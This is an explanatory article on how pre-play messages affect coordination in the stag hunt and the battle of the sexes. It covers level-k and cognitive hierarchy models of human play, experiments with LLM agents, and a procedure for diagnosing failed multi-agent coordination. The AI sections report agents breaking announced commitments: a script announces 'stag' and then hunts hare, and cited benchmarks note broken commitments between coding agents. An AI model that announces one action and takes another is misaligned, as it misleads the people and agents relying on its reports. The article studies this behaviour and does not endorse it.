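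The threshold depends on the payoffs. With the 1992 payoffs it falls to 4/7, or about 57%, because hunting hare together pays 80% as much as hunting stag together and a mismatch loses relatively more. With the Manchester payoffs of Aumann's type it rises to 6/7. The share of pairs who hunt the stag doesn't depend on the payoffs as long as hare is risk-dominant. It is 1 − *p* with one-way messages and 1 − ¾*p*² with two-way messages.

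### The battle of the sexes, level by level

In the battle of the sexes, a level-1 sender also chooses the action that does best against a random partner, which is to insist. The sender announces "insist" and then does so. A level-1 receiver believes the message and gives way. A level-2 sender expects the receiver to give way and also insists. Every pair of players at level 1 or above therefore reaches the sender's favourite outcome.

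A level-1 sender thus makes the cautious choice in both games. In the stag hunt, the sender chooses hare, which leads the pair to the worse equilibrium. In the battle of the sexes, the sender insists on their preferred outcome, as a more sophisticated sender would.

Cautious senders would behave differently in a game like Chicken, if both players earned 2.5 when both gave way. Giving way would then average 1.75 against a random partner, compared with 1.5 for insisting, so a level-1 sender would announce "give way" and let the receiver have the better outcome. Ellingsen and Östling calculate that one-way messages would lower average payoffs in this game if fewer than a third of players were level 2 and the rest were level 1 or 3. Without messages, many pairs would both give way and earn 2.5 each, but with messages they would reach unequal outcomes that average 2 per player.

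Two-way exchange has no such stable pattern in the battle of the sexes, because a player does best by giving way to someone who insists and insisting with someone who gives way. Each extra step of reasoning can therefore reverse the player's behaviour.

| Level | Announces | If the partner announces "insist" | If the partner announces "give way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either, at random | Gives way | Insists |
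| 2 | Insist | Insists | Insists |
| 3 | Give way | Gives way | Gives way |
| 4 | Insist | Gives way | Insists |
| 5 | Insist | Insists | Insists |
| 6 | Give way | Gives way | Insists |
| 7 | Insist | Gives way | Insists |

Level 8 behaves like level 2, and the six-step cycle starts again.

A level-2 player insists because they expect the partner to follow messages. A level-3 player gives way because they expect a level-2 partner who insists. A level-4 player expects the partner to give way and plans to insist, but backs down on hearing "insist", which they take as a sign of a level-2 partner.

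If everyone is at level 1, 2 or 3, players from different levels always coordinate. Two level-1 players coordinate half the time. Two level-2 players fail to coordinate because both insist, and two level-3 players fail because both give way. Two-way exchange therefore works best when players differ in how far ahead they think. With these levels, coordination can reach at most 75%, when half the players are level 1 and the rest are split equally between levels 2 and 3.

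### Longer conversations

In a 2007 working paper that became *Let's talk it over*, Crawford analysed Farrell's conversations with a level-k model before Ellingsen and Östling's paper appeared. He treats levels 0 to 3 as Ellingsen and Östling do, but his level-4 players always insist, because they take an unexpected "insist" for a mistake by a level-3 partner who will give way anyway. Few people seem to reason that far, so the difference probably matters little in practice.

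According to Ellingsen and Östling, Crawford showed that longer two-way conversations improve coordination, as Farrell had found, but by different amounts and for different reasons. Level-k players don't balance their announcements as Farrell's players do. With a plausible mix of levels, their coordination rate after a single round can exceed 50%, Farrell's limit for payoffs of 3 and 1, and it doesn't fall as the gap between the payoffs widens.

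Crawford also concludes that the "agreements" in these conversations do not reflect a full meeting of minds. In the one-round model, for example, a level-2 player who announces "insist" and a level-3 player who announces "give way" have each decided what to do before hearing the other. Their messages look like an agreement, but the level-2 player is wrong about why the partner gives way.

In the version of the model that Crawford presented in 2017, several rounds of two-way messages in the stag hunt do no better than one.

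### Why the preference for truth matters

If players had no preference for truth, messages would have no effect in this model. A level-0 player's announcement would reveal nothing about what they planned to do, so a level-1 player would ignore it. A level-2 player would expect to be ignored, and so on up the levels.

The preference for telling the truth can be tiny, since it only has to settle the choice when lying and telling the truth give the same payoff. Ellingsen and Östling expect much the same results if the preference is stronger. Cabrales and colleagues found honest senders in their experiment, which suggests that many people do have a stronger preference. However, those messages were about the senders' payoffs, and people may feel freer to change their minds about an intention than to misstate a fact.

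Level-0 players needn't be honest, or even exist, as long as level-1 players believe what they hear. The assumption that some people are truthful can therefore be replaced with the assumption that some are credulous. The messages also have to be about the sender's own plans. If players could only say "I want you to hunt stag", a level-1 player would have no reason to think the request revealed what a level-0 partner would do.

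A slight preference for telling the truth does not by itself explain why two-way messages did better than one-way messages in the 1992 stag hunt. Stefano Demichelis and Jörgen Weibull combined this preference with an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population, and found that both kinds of messages lead to the better equilibrium. In Ellingsen and Östling's model, one-way messages do not always lead there because some players reason only one step.

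### How well the levels predict the results

The levels would be a poor explanation if researchers could choose whatever mix fit each experiment. Crawford describes an independent measurement from an experiment he ran with Miguel Costa-Gomes, in which 88 people played 16 guessing games without learning the results. In each game, players tried to guess a number close to a target multiplied by their partner's guess. Different levels of reasoning led to different guesses, and 43 people matched one rule exactly in at least seven games. Of these, 20 were level 1, 12 were level 2, 3 were level 3, and 8 matched the equilibrium. Estimates for the remaining 45 people gave roughly the same proportions.

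Leaving out the equilibrium players, 57% were level 1, 34% level 2 and 9% level 3. Applying those shares to the two coordination games gives these predictions:

| Game | Messages | Predicted coordination | Observed in 1989 or 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | None | 45% | 41% or 48% |
| Battle of the sexes | One-way | 100% | 95% |
| Battle of the sexes | Two-way | 71% | 55% |
| Stag hunt | None | 0% | 0% |
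| Stag hunt | One-way | 43% | 53% |
| Stag hunt | Two-way | 76% | 91% |

The model predicts a one-way minus two-way difference of plus 29 points in the battle of the sexes and minus 33 in the stag hunt. The observed differences were plus 40 and minus 38. The fit is impressive given that the levels of reasoning were measured in unrelated games. But 57% is also the threshold for the 1992 payoffs, so the model predicts that players in that stag hunt would earn the same on average with one-way and two-way messages, whereas in the experiment they clearly earned more with two-way messages.

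The model does much worse on later stag hunt experiments. In those by Burton and colleagues and by Agranov, one-way messages brought more pairs to the stag than two-way messages did, and no mix of levels of reasoning in the model can produce that result. Crawford read the experiments as showing that two-way messages are not significantly better than one-way messages, although his model predicts that they are better.

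The model also leaves out the distrust that Clark and colleagues found in Manchester. In the model, two players who have both announced "stag" always hunt stag, but with payoffs of Aumann's type only a quarter of such pairs did. When announcements are mixed, the player who announced "hare" must be level 1 (or level 0) in the model, and a level-1 player who hears "stag" should switch to stag, but few did, even with the 1992 payoffs.

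### The cognitive hierarchy model

Some of these failures may come from players' certainty about their partner's level. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed in 2004, players instead assume their partner could be at any lower level, and weight each level by how common it is. Levels follow a Poisson distribution, so the average level determines the share of players at each one.

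The cognitive hierarchy model accounts better than the level-k model for the most common plan in Burton and colleagues' experiment, which was to announce "stag" and then match the partner's announcement. In the level-k model, only the half of level-1 players who happen to announce "stag" do this. In the cognitive hierarchy model, everyone at level 2 and above does it, unless the average level is implausibly high.

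A level-2 player who announces "stag" and hears "hare" thinks the partner is either level-0 or level-1. A level-0 partner will hunt hare, so with Aumann's payoffs, hunting stag earns 7 points less than hunting hare. A level-1 partner will follow the "stag" message, so hunting stag earns 1 point more. Hunting stag is therefore the better choice only if level-1 partners are more than seven times as common as level-0 partners. If levels follow a Poisson distribution, this requires an average level above 7.

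The same doubt makes senders less honest when messages go one way. A level-2 sender who announces "stag" loses 3 points on average by hunting stag with a level-0 receiver and gains 1 point with a level-1 receiver. If the average level is below 3, the sender will therefore hunt hare but still announce "stag", hoping that a level-1 receiver will believe it.

This is the behaviour that Aumann expected. *Appendix 3* (2008), an online supplement to Ellingsen and Östling's paper, extends the analysis to level 3 and above. For average levels between 0.547 and 1.646, these players announce "stag" but hunt hare, and they ignore "stag" messages from others. (The lower limit should probably be 0.378, since the formula behind 0.547 counts level-1 senders among those who announce "stag", although in this game they announce "hare".)

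Charness's Barcelona experiment supports one part of this account and contradicts another. Senders who hunted hare always lied with payoffs of Aumann's type, as the cognitive hierarchy model predicts, but seldom with the 1992 payoffs. The level-k model predicts that they will honestly announce "hare" in both games. However, 89% of senders with payoffs of Aumann's type hunted stag. The cognitive hierarchy model can produce that figure only with an average level of about 3.6, far above the estimates from the guessing games. The model also predicts that senders will respond to the risk of hunting stag alone, but Charness found that this risk made little difference.

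The cognitive hierarchy model doesn't explain the distrust in Manchester either. *Appendix 3* finds that, with two-way messages and Aumann's payoffs, players at level 2 and above always both choose stag when they meet each other, as they do in the level-k model.

### First encounters and repeated rounds

Most of the evidence comes from repeated rounds, so it is a weak test of models of first encounters. Ellingsen and Östling point out that players may learn what others do or start to reason further ahead, so high coordination in later rounds doesn't show how many steps of reasoning they used at the start.

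The first announcements in Manchester fit the models better. In the first two games there, 66% of players announced "stag" in the first round. If level-1 players announce it half the time and higher-level players always do, this implies that 68% were level 1, not far from the 57% in the guessing games. By the fourth round, 88% announced "stag", which would imply that only 24% were still level 1. The level-k model would then predict that 96% of pairs hunt the stag, but the overall rate was well below that in both games, possibly because players learned to announce "stag" without learning to trust such announcements.

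Early choices can still determine how a session ends. Crawford describes an experiment in which groups of seven repeatedly chose an effort level from 1 to 14, with payoffs that depended on their own choice and the group's median. Almost every group converged on a low equilibrium if it started low and a high one if it started high. Differences in the first few rounds could have similar effects in a stag hunt, which may be why Cooper and colleagues and Burton and colleagues both saw such large differences between sessions. Level-k reasoning may explain a group's initial choices, but we need a separate account of learning to explain how those choices change in later rounds.

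A cleaner test uses games that people play only once. In *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?*, Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström (2018) studied one-way messages in eight such games. People used the messages both to coordinate and to deceive. The messages also changed people's beliefs and actions in games that perfectly rational players could solve without talking. Equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy model together explained many of the patterns, but Ellingsen and colleagues found the behaviour of sophisticated senders especially hard to fit to any existing model.

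## What AI agents do when they can exchange messages before play

Researchers have also run these games with large language models as players. Each model receives the rules and payoffs as a text prompt, writes a message if the design allows one, reads any message from its partner, and names an action. The models earn points but no money. An experimenter can pair a model with a copy of itself, which is impossible with human players, and can repeat the same encounter hundreds of times.

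No known experiment tests AI agents with both one-way and two-way messages in both the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes, though one may exist because the field is moving fast. The experiments below mostly compare play with messages to play without them. They therefore don't show how the effects of one-way and two-way messages differ in either game, and nearly all their results concern messages from all the players.

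### Play without messages

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. The games included two versions each of the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes. In the battle of the sexes, players earned 10 from their preferred outcome and 7 from the other. In one stag hunt, stag was the better choice only if a player was more than two-thirds sure the partner would choose it too. In the other, the player had to be more than three-quarters sure.

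The models differed enormously in how often they cooperated in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, from 1.5% to 71.5%. They differed much less in coordination, where every model scored between 0.62 and 0.85. But this score is an average over six games, and the paper gives no separate rate for the battle of the sexes or the stag hunt. (The full data are public, so the rates could be calculated.)

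The average is also hard to interpret because it counts every round with matching choices as a success, even when both players hunt hare. It also counts matches in matching pennies, a game that one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. Sensible players match half the time in that game, so a pair that coordinated perfectly in the other five games would score only about 0.92.

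The nine most advanced models played only against scripted opponents, such as one that always picks the same option, rather than against each other. They played each game once against each script. A model only has to detect the pattern to coordinate with such a script.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four small models in a two-player stag hunt. When the models could not talk, both players hunted stag in 56% of rounds. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) used a four-player stag hunt in which all four must hunt the stag to catch it. Without communication, the cooperation rate was 0% when the players were four different models and 52% when they were two pairs of models from the same family.

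The evidence for the battle of the sexes comes from *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), which used the same payoffs of 10 and 7. Without messages, pairs of GPT-4o agents almost never coordinated at the start of ten-round games, but did so moderately often by the end. They started far below the 48% coordination rate that players would reach with these payoffs by randomising independently in the mixed equilibrium. Two copies of a model in mirror-image positions tend to do the same thing, either both insisting on their preferred option or both giving way, so they mismatch.

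### Messages in the stag hunt

Lorè and colleagues used a two-way exchange in which each agent wrote one sentence. The models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, played ten rounds with the same partner and did not know when the game would end. The researchers ran 100 pairs for each model in each of six settings, such as a business or a team, with and without messages.

Messages raised the share of rounds in which both players hunted stag from 56% to 83%. They also made the agents steadier. Without messages, an agent changed its action from one round to the next 54% of the time on average, and with messages only 15% of the time. The averages hide two very different groups of models:

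| Model | Changed action, no messages | Changed action, messages | Hunted stag, no messages | Hunted stag, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% | 10% | 48% | 92% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 81% | 15% | 57% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17% | 12% | 91% | 92% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 25% | 25% | 87% | 86% |

Almost all of the improvement came from Qwen and Granite. Without messages, most agents of both models switched between stag and hare every round for the whole game. Gemma and Falcon already hunted stag most of the time, and messages barely affected how often they did so.

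The rise from 56% to 83% is not reassuring, because the payoffs favored hunting stag. Each player got 5 if both hunted stag and 1 if both hunted hare. If they chose differently, the hare hunter got 3 and the stag hunter got 0. Stag is then the better choice for anyone more than one-third sure that the partner will hunt stag, so it is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. In the 1992 human experiment, players had to be more than 80% sure.

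The same models also played Harmony, a game in which one action is best whatever the partner does, so players need no reassurance about each other. Qwen and Granite still alternated, and messages raised joint play of the better action from 58% to 83%, almost the same gain as in the stag hunt. Messages therefore seem to have reduced a tendency to alternate that had little to do with the risk of hunting alone.

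Lorè and colleagues also replayed decisions from all four of their games with the latest message changed or removed. Compared with no message, the partner's real message lowered Qwen's expected rate of switching by 13 percentage points, and four irrelevant sentences, about the colour of the sky and similar facts, lowered it by 7 points. For Falcon, the real message and the irrelevant text had about the same effect. But when the prompt presented the irrelevant sentences as the partner's message, all four models became less steady than with the real one. The content of a message therefore mattered, but extra text alone could account for part of its effect.

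The four-player game is a better test of reassurance. In Madmoun and Lahlou's version, everyone earns 10 if all four hunt stag, a hare hunter always earns 3, and a stag hunter earns nothing if anyone hunts hare. Stag is the better choice only if there is more than a 30% chance that all three others will hunt it. If they choose independently, each must be about 67% likely to hunt stag. As in the 1992 game, a hare hunter gains nothing by misleading the others.

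The players were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. In three-round games, cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7% when each player could broadcast one word to the group before acting. In groups of two same-family pairs, it rose from 52% to 100%. The agents could choose any word, and 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds were "stag". Words such as "together" were less effective, perhaps because they do not name an action.

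Some of the jump may come from differences in the instructions. In the message stage, agents were told to "send a message that will help you coordinate with others", which made coordination a stated goal. Agents playing without messages were instead asked to consider "the risk of coordination failure". A fairer comparison would give both groups the same advice.

Madmoun and Lahlou report the same pattern for the more advanced models GPT-4o and o1-preview, but they tested those models in a public goods game, where players decide how much to pay into a common pot. The pot was multiplied by four and shared among four players, so players got back every token they contributed. Because players lost nothing by contributing, the result is weak evidence about whether messages help these models in a stag hunt.

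Messages helped GPT-4o less in a two-player stag hunt run by Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) in *When Numbers Start Talking*. The prompt gave each agent a cooperative or a selfish personality, which its partner did not know. In one-shot play between a cooperative and a selfish agent, messages in ordinary English reduced cooperation. In ten-round games, the same kind of pair cooperated more in the final round with English messages than with any other form of communication or with none. Two cooperative agents always ended up cooperating fully, with or without messages.

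A selfish agent may reveal its selfishness in its first message, or a cooperative agent may infer too much from that message, whereas in later rounds the partner's actions can correct the impression. This is a guess, because the paper does not analyse the content of the English messages.

In other conditions, the agents had to communicate by sending ten numbers with no agreed meaning. GPT-4o did not pick these at random, and in the one-shot stag hunt, 33% of the decimal numbers were 4, the payoff for hunting stag together. The agents may not have meant the number as a promise, however, and decimal messages were also associated with less cooperation in one-shot games between a cooperative and a selfish agent.

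### Broken promises and missing messages

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) tested what happens when an agent breaks an agreement to hunt stag. They used the same four-player game as the earlier experiment with honest messages and, at first, the same four models. Even with no dishonest agent, coordination was lower than in that experiment. All four agents hunted stag in 77% of rounds, and individual agents chose stag 98% of the time in the first of five rounds but 85% in the last.

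The researchers then replaced one agent with a script that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted hare. This made coordination impossible, so the group's coordination rate was necessarily 0%. The other three agents hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second, after seeing that the scripted agent had hunted hare despite its message. In the fifth round, they still hunted stag 38% of the time, although the hunt could not succeed.

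After the first betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to hare for the rest of the game in every trial, while Qwen did so in 2 of 15 trials and Llama in 3 of 13. Mixtral and DeepSeek averaged 2.42 points a round, almost exactly what an agent gets by losing the first round and then hunting hare four times. Qwen and Llama averaged 0.45. After four rounds of betrayal, one Qwen agent wrote that the friendly words "might indicate a growing trust among the players".

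This pattern appeared in a two-player version as well as in groups of four. Mixtral switched permanently to hare in all nine trials in which its partner was the dishonest script, while Qwen went back to hunting stag at least once in each of its 11 trials. Whether AI agents stop trusting messages after a broken promise, as many human players did, seems to depend heavily on the model.

GPT-4o sometimes hunted hare before anyone had broken a promise. In one group of models, it did so in the first round of 8 of 13 trials. In one of those trials, it noted that everyone had announced some form of "stag" but treated the differences in capitalization as a possible sign of uncertainty.

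El Mir and colleagues also varied whose messages each agent could see. In the ring, each agent saw only the messages of its two neighbours. In the star, one central agent saw every message, and the others saw only the central agent's. The star is the closest any of these experiments comes to a one-way message, since one agent's messages reach all the rest, but the others also send messages, which the central agent reads.

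| Who hears whom | Agents told about the limits | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears everyone | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

Each rate is the share of rounds in which all four hunted stag. El Mir and colleagues conclude that missing messages alone do not prevent coordination, and that agents become cautious when they start reasoning about what they cannot see.

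The conclusion is plausible, but the two sets of prompts differed in other ways. The prompts for agents who knew about the limits also included the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other agents' prompts left out the number of players and hid what unseen players had done in earlier rounds. These differences mattered even when every message was visible, since coordination was 70% with one prompt and 100% with the other.

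The results still fit the reassurance account of human play in the stag hunt. An agent that has read two "stag" messages may have no reason to doubt the group unless it knows there is a silent fourth player, in which case it has to guess what that player will do.

Twenty trials per condition is also weaker evidence than twenty independent trials would be. The researchers set the models to give nearly the same reply to the same prompt, so many of the trials may have been near-repeats.

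### Messages when preferences conflict

Only Buscemi and colleagues' 2025 experiment let agents exchange messages in the battle of the sexes. It used GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, with the same cooperative and selfish personalities. Games lasted one or ten rounds. Before each choice, each agent sent a message in its own words. The paper doesn't say whether the agents wrote simultaneously or whether one could read the other's message before writing its own.

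Messages often did not help. In the ten-round games, GPT-4o agents' coordination improved only slightly over time when they could talk, and it stayed below the level they reached without talking. Llama agents' coordination rose modestly over the rounds without messages and fell slightly with them. In Vietnamese, Llama agents earned at least as many points with messages as without them, but in English and Arabic they often earned slightly fewer with messages, especially in one-shot games.

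The paper charts total points and how well the choices matched, but gives no coordination rate to compare with the human figures. The researchers ran each combination of conditions only ten times, and they describe the results as unstable, with wide confidence intervals. The results show that messages did not reliably help, but they are too imprecise to establish how much harm messages did.

Even a lack of benefit from messages is surprising, because the conflict is fairly mild with payoffs of 10 and 7. Farrell's model predicts that one round of simultaneous messages would raise coordination from 48% to 71%. But Farrell's players randomise their announcements, so one may propose its own favourite outcome while the other proposes the same one. Copies of the same AI model might both propose their own favourite, or both propose the other's. If each then followed the other's message, they would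 still fail to coordinate.

The messages were long enough to contain more than a bare announcement, averaging about 290 characters for GPT-4o and 420 for Llama in English one-shot games. Words such as "preference" and "appreciate" were among the most common, which suggests some courtesy but does not show who offered to give way. Buscemi and colleagues call for a closer analysis of the messages' meaning, which would be needed to tell the two kinds of deadlock apart.

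GPT-4o also did slightly worse with messages in the prisoner's dilemma, in all three languages, so conflict over who gives way may not be the whole explanation either. The model may have handled messages badly in general, at least with these prompts.

Lorè and colleagues also included Snowdrift, a game of conflict similar to Chicken, in their experiment. If one player insists and the other gives way, the player who insists earns 5 and the other earns 1. If both give way, they earn 3 each, and if both insist, they earn nothing. The equilibria are the two unequal outcomes, as in the battle of the sexes.

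Messages reduced the share of rounds in which one agent insisted and the other gave way, from 27% to 18%. The share in which both gave way rose from 48% to 75%, and the share in which both insisted fell from 25% to 6%. The agents earned more by choosing the same action, without either having to accept the worse side of an unequal outcome, a solution that is not available in the battle of the sexes.

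The 2026 study by Buscemi and colleagues covers Harmony, Snowdrift, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, but not the battle of the sexes. Of its four games, only Snowdrift should raise the question of who gives way. However, the payoffs printed for Snowdrift are 3 each or 1 each when the players choose the same action, and 5 and 0 when they choose differently. These payoffs make it a second prisoner's dilemma, because one action is always better whatever the partner does, yet both players would be better off if neither took it. Unless the payoffs are a misprint, the finding that messages had no visible effect in one-shot Snowdrift is not evidence about whether messages help players settle who gives way.

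### How the experiments compare

| Experiment | Game | Players | Rounds | Messages | Effect of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorè and colleagues | Stag hunt | 2 | 10 | Simultaneous, one sentence | Both hunt stag: 56% to 83% |
| Madmoun and Lahlou | Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | Simultaneous, one word | Cooperation: 0% to 96.7%, or 52% to 100% |
| El Mir and colleagues | Stag hunt | 4 | 5 | Simultaneous, one word | 77% with honest messages; no test without messages |
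| Buscemi and colleagues (2026) | Stag hunt | 2 | 1 or 10 | English or numbers, order not stated | Mixed personalities: English lowers one-shot cooperation, highest in repeated play |
| Buscemi and colleagues (2025) | Battle of the sexes | 2 | 1 or 10 | Free text, order not stated | Often no gain, sometimes a loss |

The table is only weak evidence that two-way messages help AI agents in the stag hunt but not in the battle of the sexes, the pattern found with people in 1989 and 1992. The stag hunt results come mainly from different models than the battle-of-the-sexes results, with short messages and different prompts. GPT-4o is the only model that exchanged messages in two-player versions of both games, and its results in the stag hunt were mixed as well.

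None of the experiments lets one agent speak while the other only listens. We don't know whether an AI sender would claim its favourite outcome in the battle of the sexes, or whether the receiver would give way. We also don't know whether a single "stag" message would be enough for two agents to coordinate on stag. The star comes closest to testing this, but it had four players, and the prompt changed along with the messages.

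None of them clearly has agents speak in turn either. Lorè and colleagues' program generated the two messages one after the other, but it held back the first until both were ready, so neither agent could reply to the other. Skipping that step would be enough to make the exchange sequential, so the missing detail in the battle of the sexes experiment matters.

Most of these results also differ from the classic human experiments because they come from longer games in which agents kept the same partners and could see what had happened in earlier rounds, whereas people in the 1989 and 1992 experiments kept changing partners. A pair of agents that coordinates in round ten may be relying on its history rather than its latest messages. In El Mir and colleagues' first round, 98% of agents hunted stag without any such history, so that figure is better evidence for the effect of the messages themselves.

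All the models in these experiments are older than today's most advanced models. The version of GPT-4o that played the battle of the sexes dates from November 2024, and Llama 4 Maverick from April 2025. El Mir and colleagues included the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 in some groups. It stopped hunting stag after a betrayal in all 17 trials with four players but in only 8 of 14 with six. The newest models that Affonso tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played both coordination games without messages.

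Newer models may behave quite differently. In Affonso's cooperation games, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. In most of those games, self-interest conflicts with the common good, so the rates do not apply to the battle of the sexes or the stag hunt. They do show that successive models from the same company can play the same games very differently.

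## Using the contrast to find out why AI agents failed to coordinate

Suppose two AI coding agents each write half of a program, and the halves work together only if both use the same data format. Each agent keeps its own format, and the program fails. Each may have left the rewriting to the other, as in the battle of the sexes. Or both might prefer a new shared format, but neither switches because an agent that switches alone breaks its own half, as in the stag hunt. The logs of the failed run can look the same in both cases.

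An operator can try to find out why AI agents failed to coordinate by repeating the task, once with one-way messages and once with a two-way exchange. This test relies on the rule in *Alternative institutions for resolving coordination problems* that one-way messages resolve conflict and two-way exchanges build confidence. If the agents coordinate with one-way messages but not with a two-way exchange, they probably couldn't settle who should give way. If the two-way exchange works better, they probably lacked confidence in each other.

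This probe is an inference from experiments on people, and no known study has validated it on AI agents. Even for people, the rule about confidence did not always hold in the later stag hunt experiments.

### The procedure

1. Run the failed task several times without messages, to see how often it fails.
2. Let only the first agent announce what it intends to do. The second agent reads the announcement, and then both act.
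3. Do the same with the second agent as the only sender.
4. Let both agents announce their intentions, and deliver neither message until both agents have finished writing.
5. Compare the success rates, using a definition of success that you chose before the first run.

The models, prompts, tools and settings stay the same in every condition. Each run should start with an empty memory, because agents that remember earlier runs could take turns, as many pairs did in the experiment by Bjedov and colleagues. The messages should have the same format in every condition. Dugar and Shahriar found that giving reasons helped people in stag hunts where stating an intention did not, so it would be unfair to compare a one-way message that gives reasons with a two-way exchange that doesn't. An agent that gets no message can get a neutral sentence instead, since Lorè and colleagues found that irrelevant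 text can change how a model plays.

The experiment closest to this procedure is in *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), which kept the model and task fixed and varied the messages. It used the dining philosophers problem from computer science, in which five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five grab the fork on their left at once, nobody can eat. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents got stuck in 90% of runs without messages, in 87% with one round of simultaneous messages, and in none of 20 runs with three rounds.

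Hasan and BusiReddyGari did not test one-way messages, so their results don't show how one-way and two-way messages differ. But anyone who had tried only one round of messages would have concluded that messages were useless for this task. If one round fails, a three-round condition is worth adding.

### Written payoffs and actual aims

The operator needs to compare one-way and two-way messages because the agents may not reliably pursue the payoffs in the prompt. Ellingsen and Östling warn that payoff tables leave out some of what people care about, and this warning applies to prompts too.

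A prompt may offer both coding agents the same score for a working program, while their training has left each with a tendency to keep its own code or to accept whatever its partner proposes. The operator is then in much the same position as the uninformed player in McDaniel's (2011) experiment, *Coordination in games with incomplete information*, where two players decide whether to enter a market and only one knows whether the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. To use the probe, the operator only has to observe how the agents' behaviour changes with different messages, and doesn't need to know their aims.

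The one-way runs can also give more direct evidence of which outcome each agent prefers, so it helps to let each agent be the sender in turn. A sender that expects its partner to follow has reason to announce the outcome it prefers. If each coding agent announces it will keep its own format, they probably prefer different outcomes. If both announce the new shared format, conflicting preferences are an unlikely explanation for the failure, whatever the success rates are.

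### Patterns to look for

| Likely problem | No messages | One-way message | Two-way exchange | Signs in the messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives way | Often fails | Nearly always succeeds, usually on the sender's favourite outcome | Little better than no messages | Both insist, or both give way |
| Lack of confidence | Both usually play safe | Helps, but by very different amounts | Best in 1992, worse than one-way in two later experiments | Both favour the same outcome, but may not trust each other's announcements |
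| Unclear: no response to any message | Fails | Fails | Fails | Depends on the cause |

Results that suggest the problem is "who gives way" don't prove that the agents want different things. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studied failures between agents that always receive the same reward. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light bulb without losing points, but the pair hasn't agreed whether "on" means cat or dog. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees the pair a net 5.

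In one failed run, Gemini 3 Pro used "on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2 read it as dog and called this the natural convention. If one agent could have announced a rule in words beforehand, the other could have followed it, but if both had announced rules at once, the rules might have clashed. In that case, one-way messages would work better than two-way messages, even though neither agent would gain more from one rule than from the other.

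The pattern therefore shows that the agents need a tie-breaker, but not why they need one. To find out whether they also have conflicting aims, the operator can replace one agent with a script that proposes each possible outcome in turn. An agent with no preference should accept each one about equally often.

If the agents fail the task under every condition, many causes remain possible. The agents may not do what they announce. *CooperBench* (2026) found that being able to communicate did not by itself improve coordination among coding agents, and traced the failures to missing information, broken commitments and wrong expectations about the partner. The agents' aims may also resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by breaking any agreement.

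Other failures happen after the agents have agreed. *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests teams of agents that operate computers, found that even GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 failed more than 58% of closing actions. They often did not release files they had locked or hand a task on to another agent. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), where each agent holds part of the information needed for an answer, 37% of failures came from agents that submitted an answer too early and 29% from calculation errors by agents that had received all the data. Another 30% came from agents that communicated actively but never settled on one answer. Only the last of these three problems looks like one that a better exchange of intentions might solve.

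One-way and two-way messages may also help a little and by the same amount, as they did in Agranov's stag hunt with unequal payoffs. A contrast near zero can therefore mean that the agents lack confidence and also disagree about what would be fair.

### What the messages add

Success rates leave out much of the evidence, because the operator can also compare what the agents announced with what they did.

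A tie-breaker should help if both agents insist on their preferred outcome or both give way. Telling agents to be more accommodating would make things worse if both already give way.

If both agents announce "stag" and then hunt hare, they agree on the goal but do not act on the agreement. Burton and colleagues saw some groups of people settle into this habit. More messages of the same kind are unlikely to help, since the agents are already saying the right thing. They may need a binding commitment, or a lower penalty for hunting stag alone.

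Sometimes nobody proposes the better outcome. In Agranov's unequal game, both players announced the better equilibrium in only 28% of two-way exchanges. The coordination rate was also 28%, so the players mostly failed before trust became an issue.

The operator should record what each agent chose, what its partner was told and what the system carried out, because these can differ. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played a stag hunt that needed at least three stag hunters. For some agents, the simulator reversed the choice before showing it to the others and carrying it out. When it did this to four of the five, the hunt succeeded in 12% of rounds, but the agents' original choices would have succeeded in 78%. An operator who saw only the results would have blamed the agents for a fault in the system around them.

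### A worked example

Suppose the operator runs the task 20 times with one-way messages, with each agent as the sender in ten runs, and 20 times with two-way messages. The agents succeed in 12 of the one-way runs and 8 of the two-way runs. Which game do these results resemble?

One way to answer is to ask how probable the result would be if the agents succeeded at the same rates as people in each game. If the true rates are *p* with one-way messages and *r* with a two-way exchange, the probability of the result is proportional to

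*p*¹² × (1 − *p*)⁸ × *r*⁸ × (1 − *r*)¹².

The ratio between two such values is a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result favours one set of rates over the other.

| Source of the rates | One-way rate | Two-way rate | Expected successes in 20 one-way runs | Expected successes in 20 two-way runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, 1992 | 53% | 91% | 10.6 | 18.2 |
| Battle of the sexes, 1989 | 95% | 55% | 19 | 11 |
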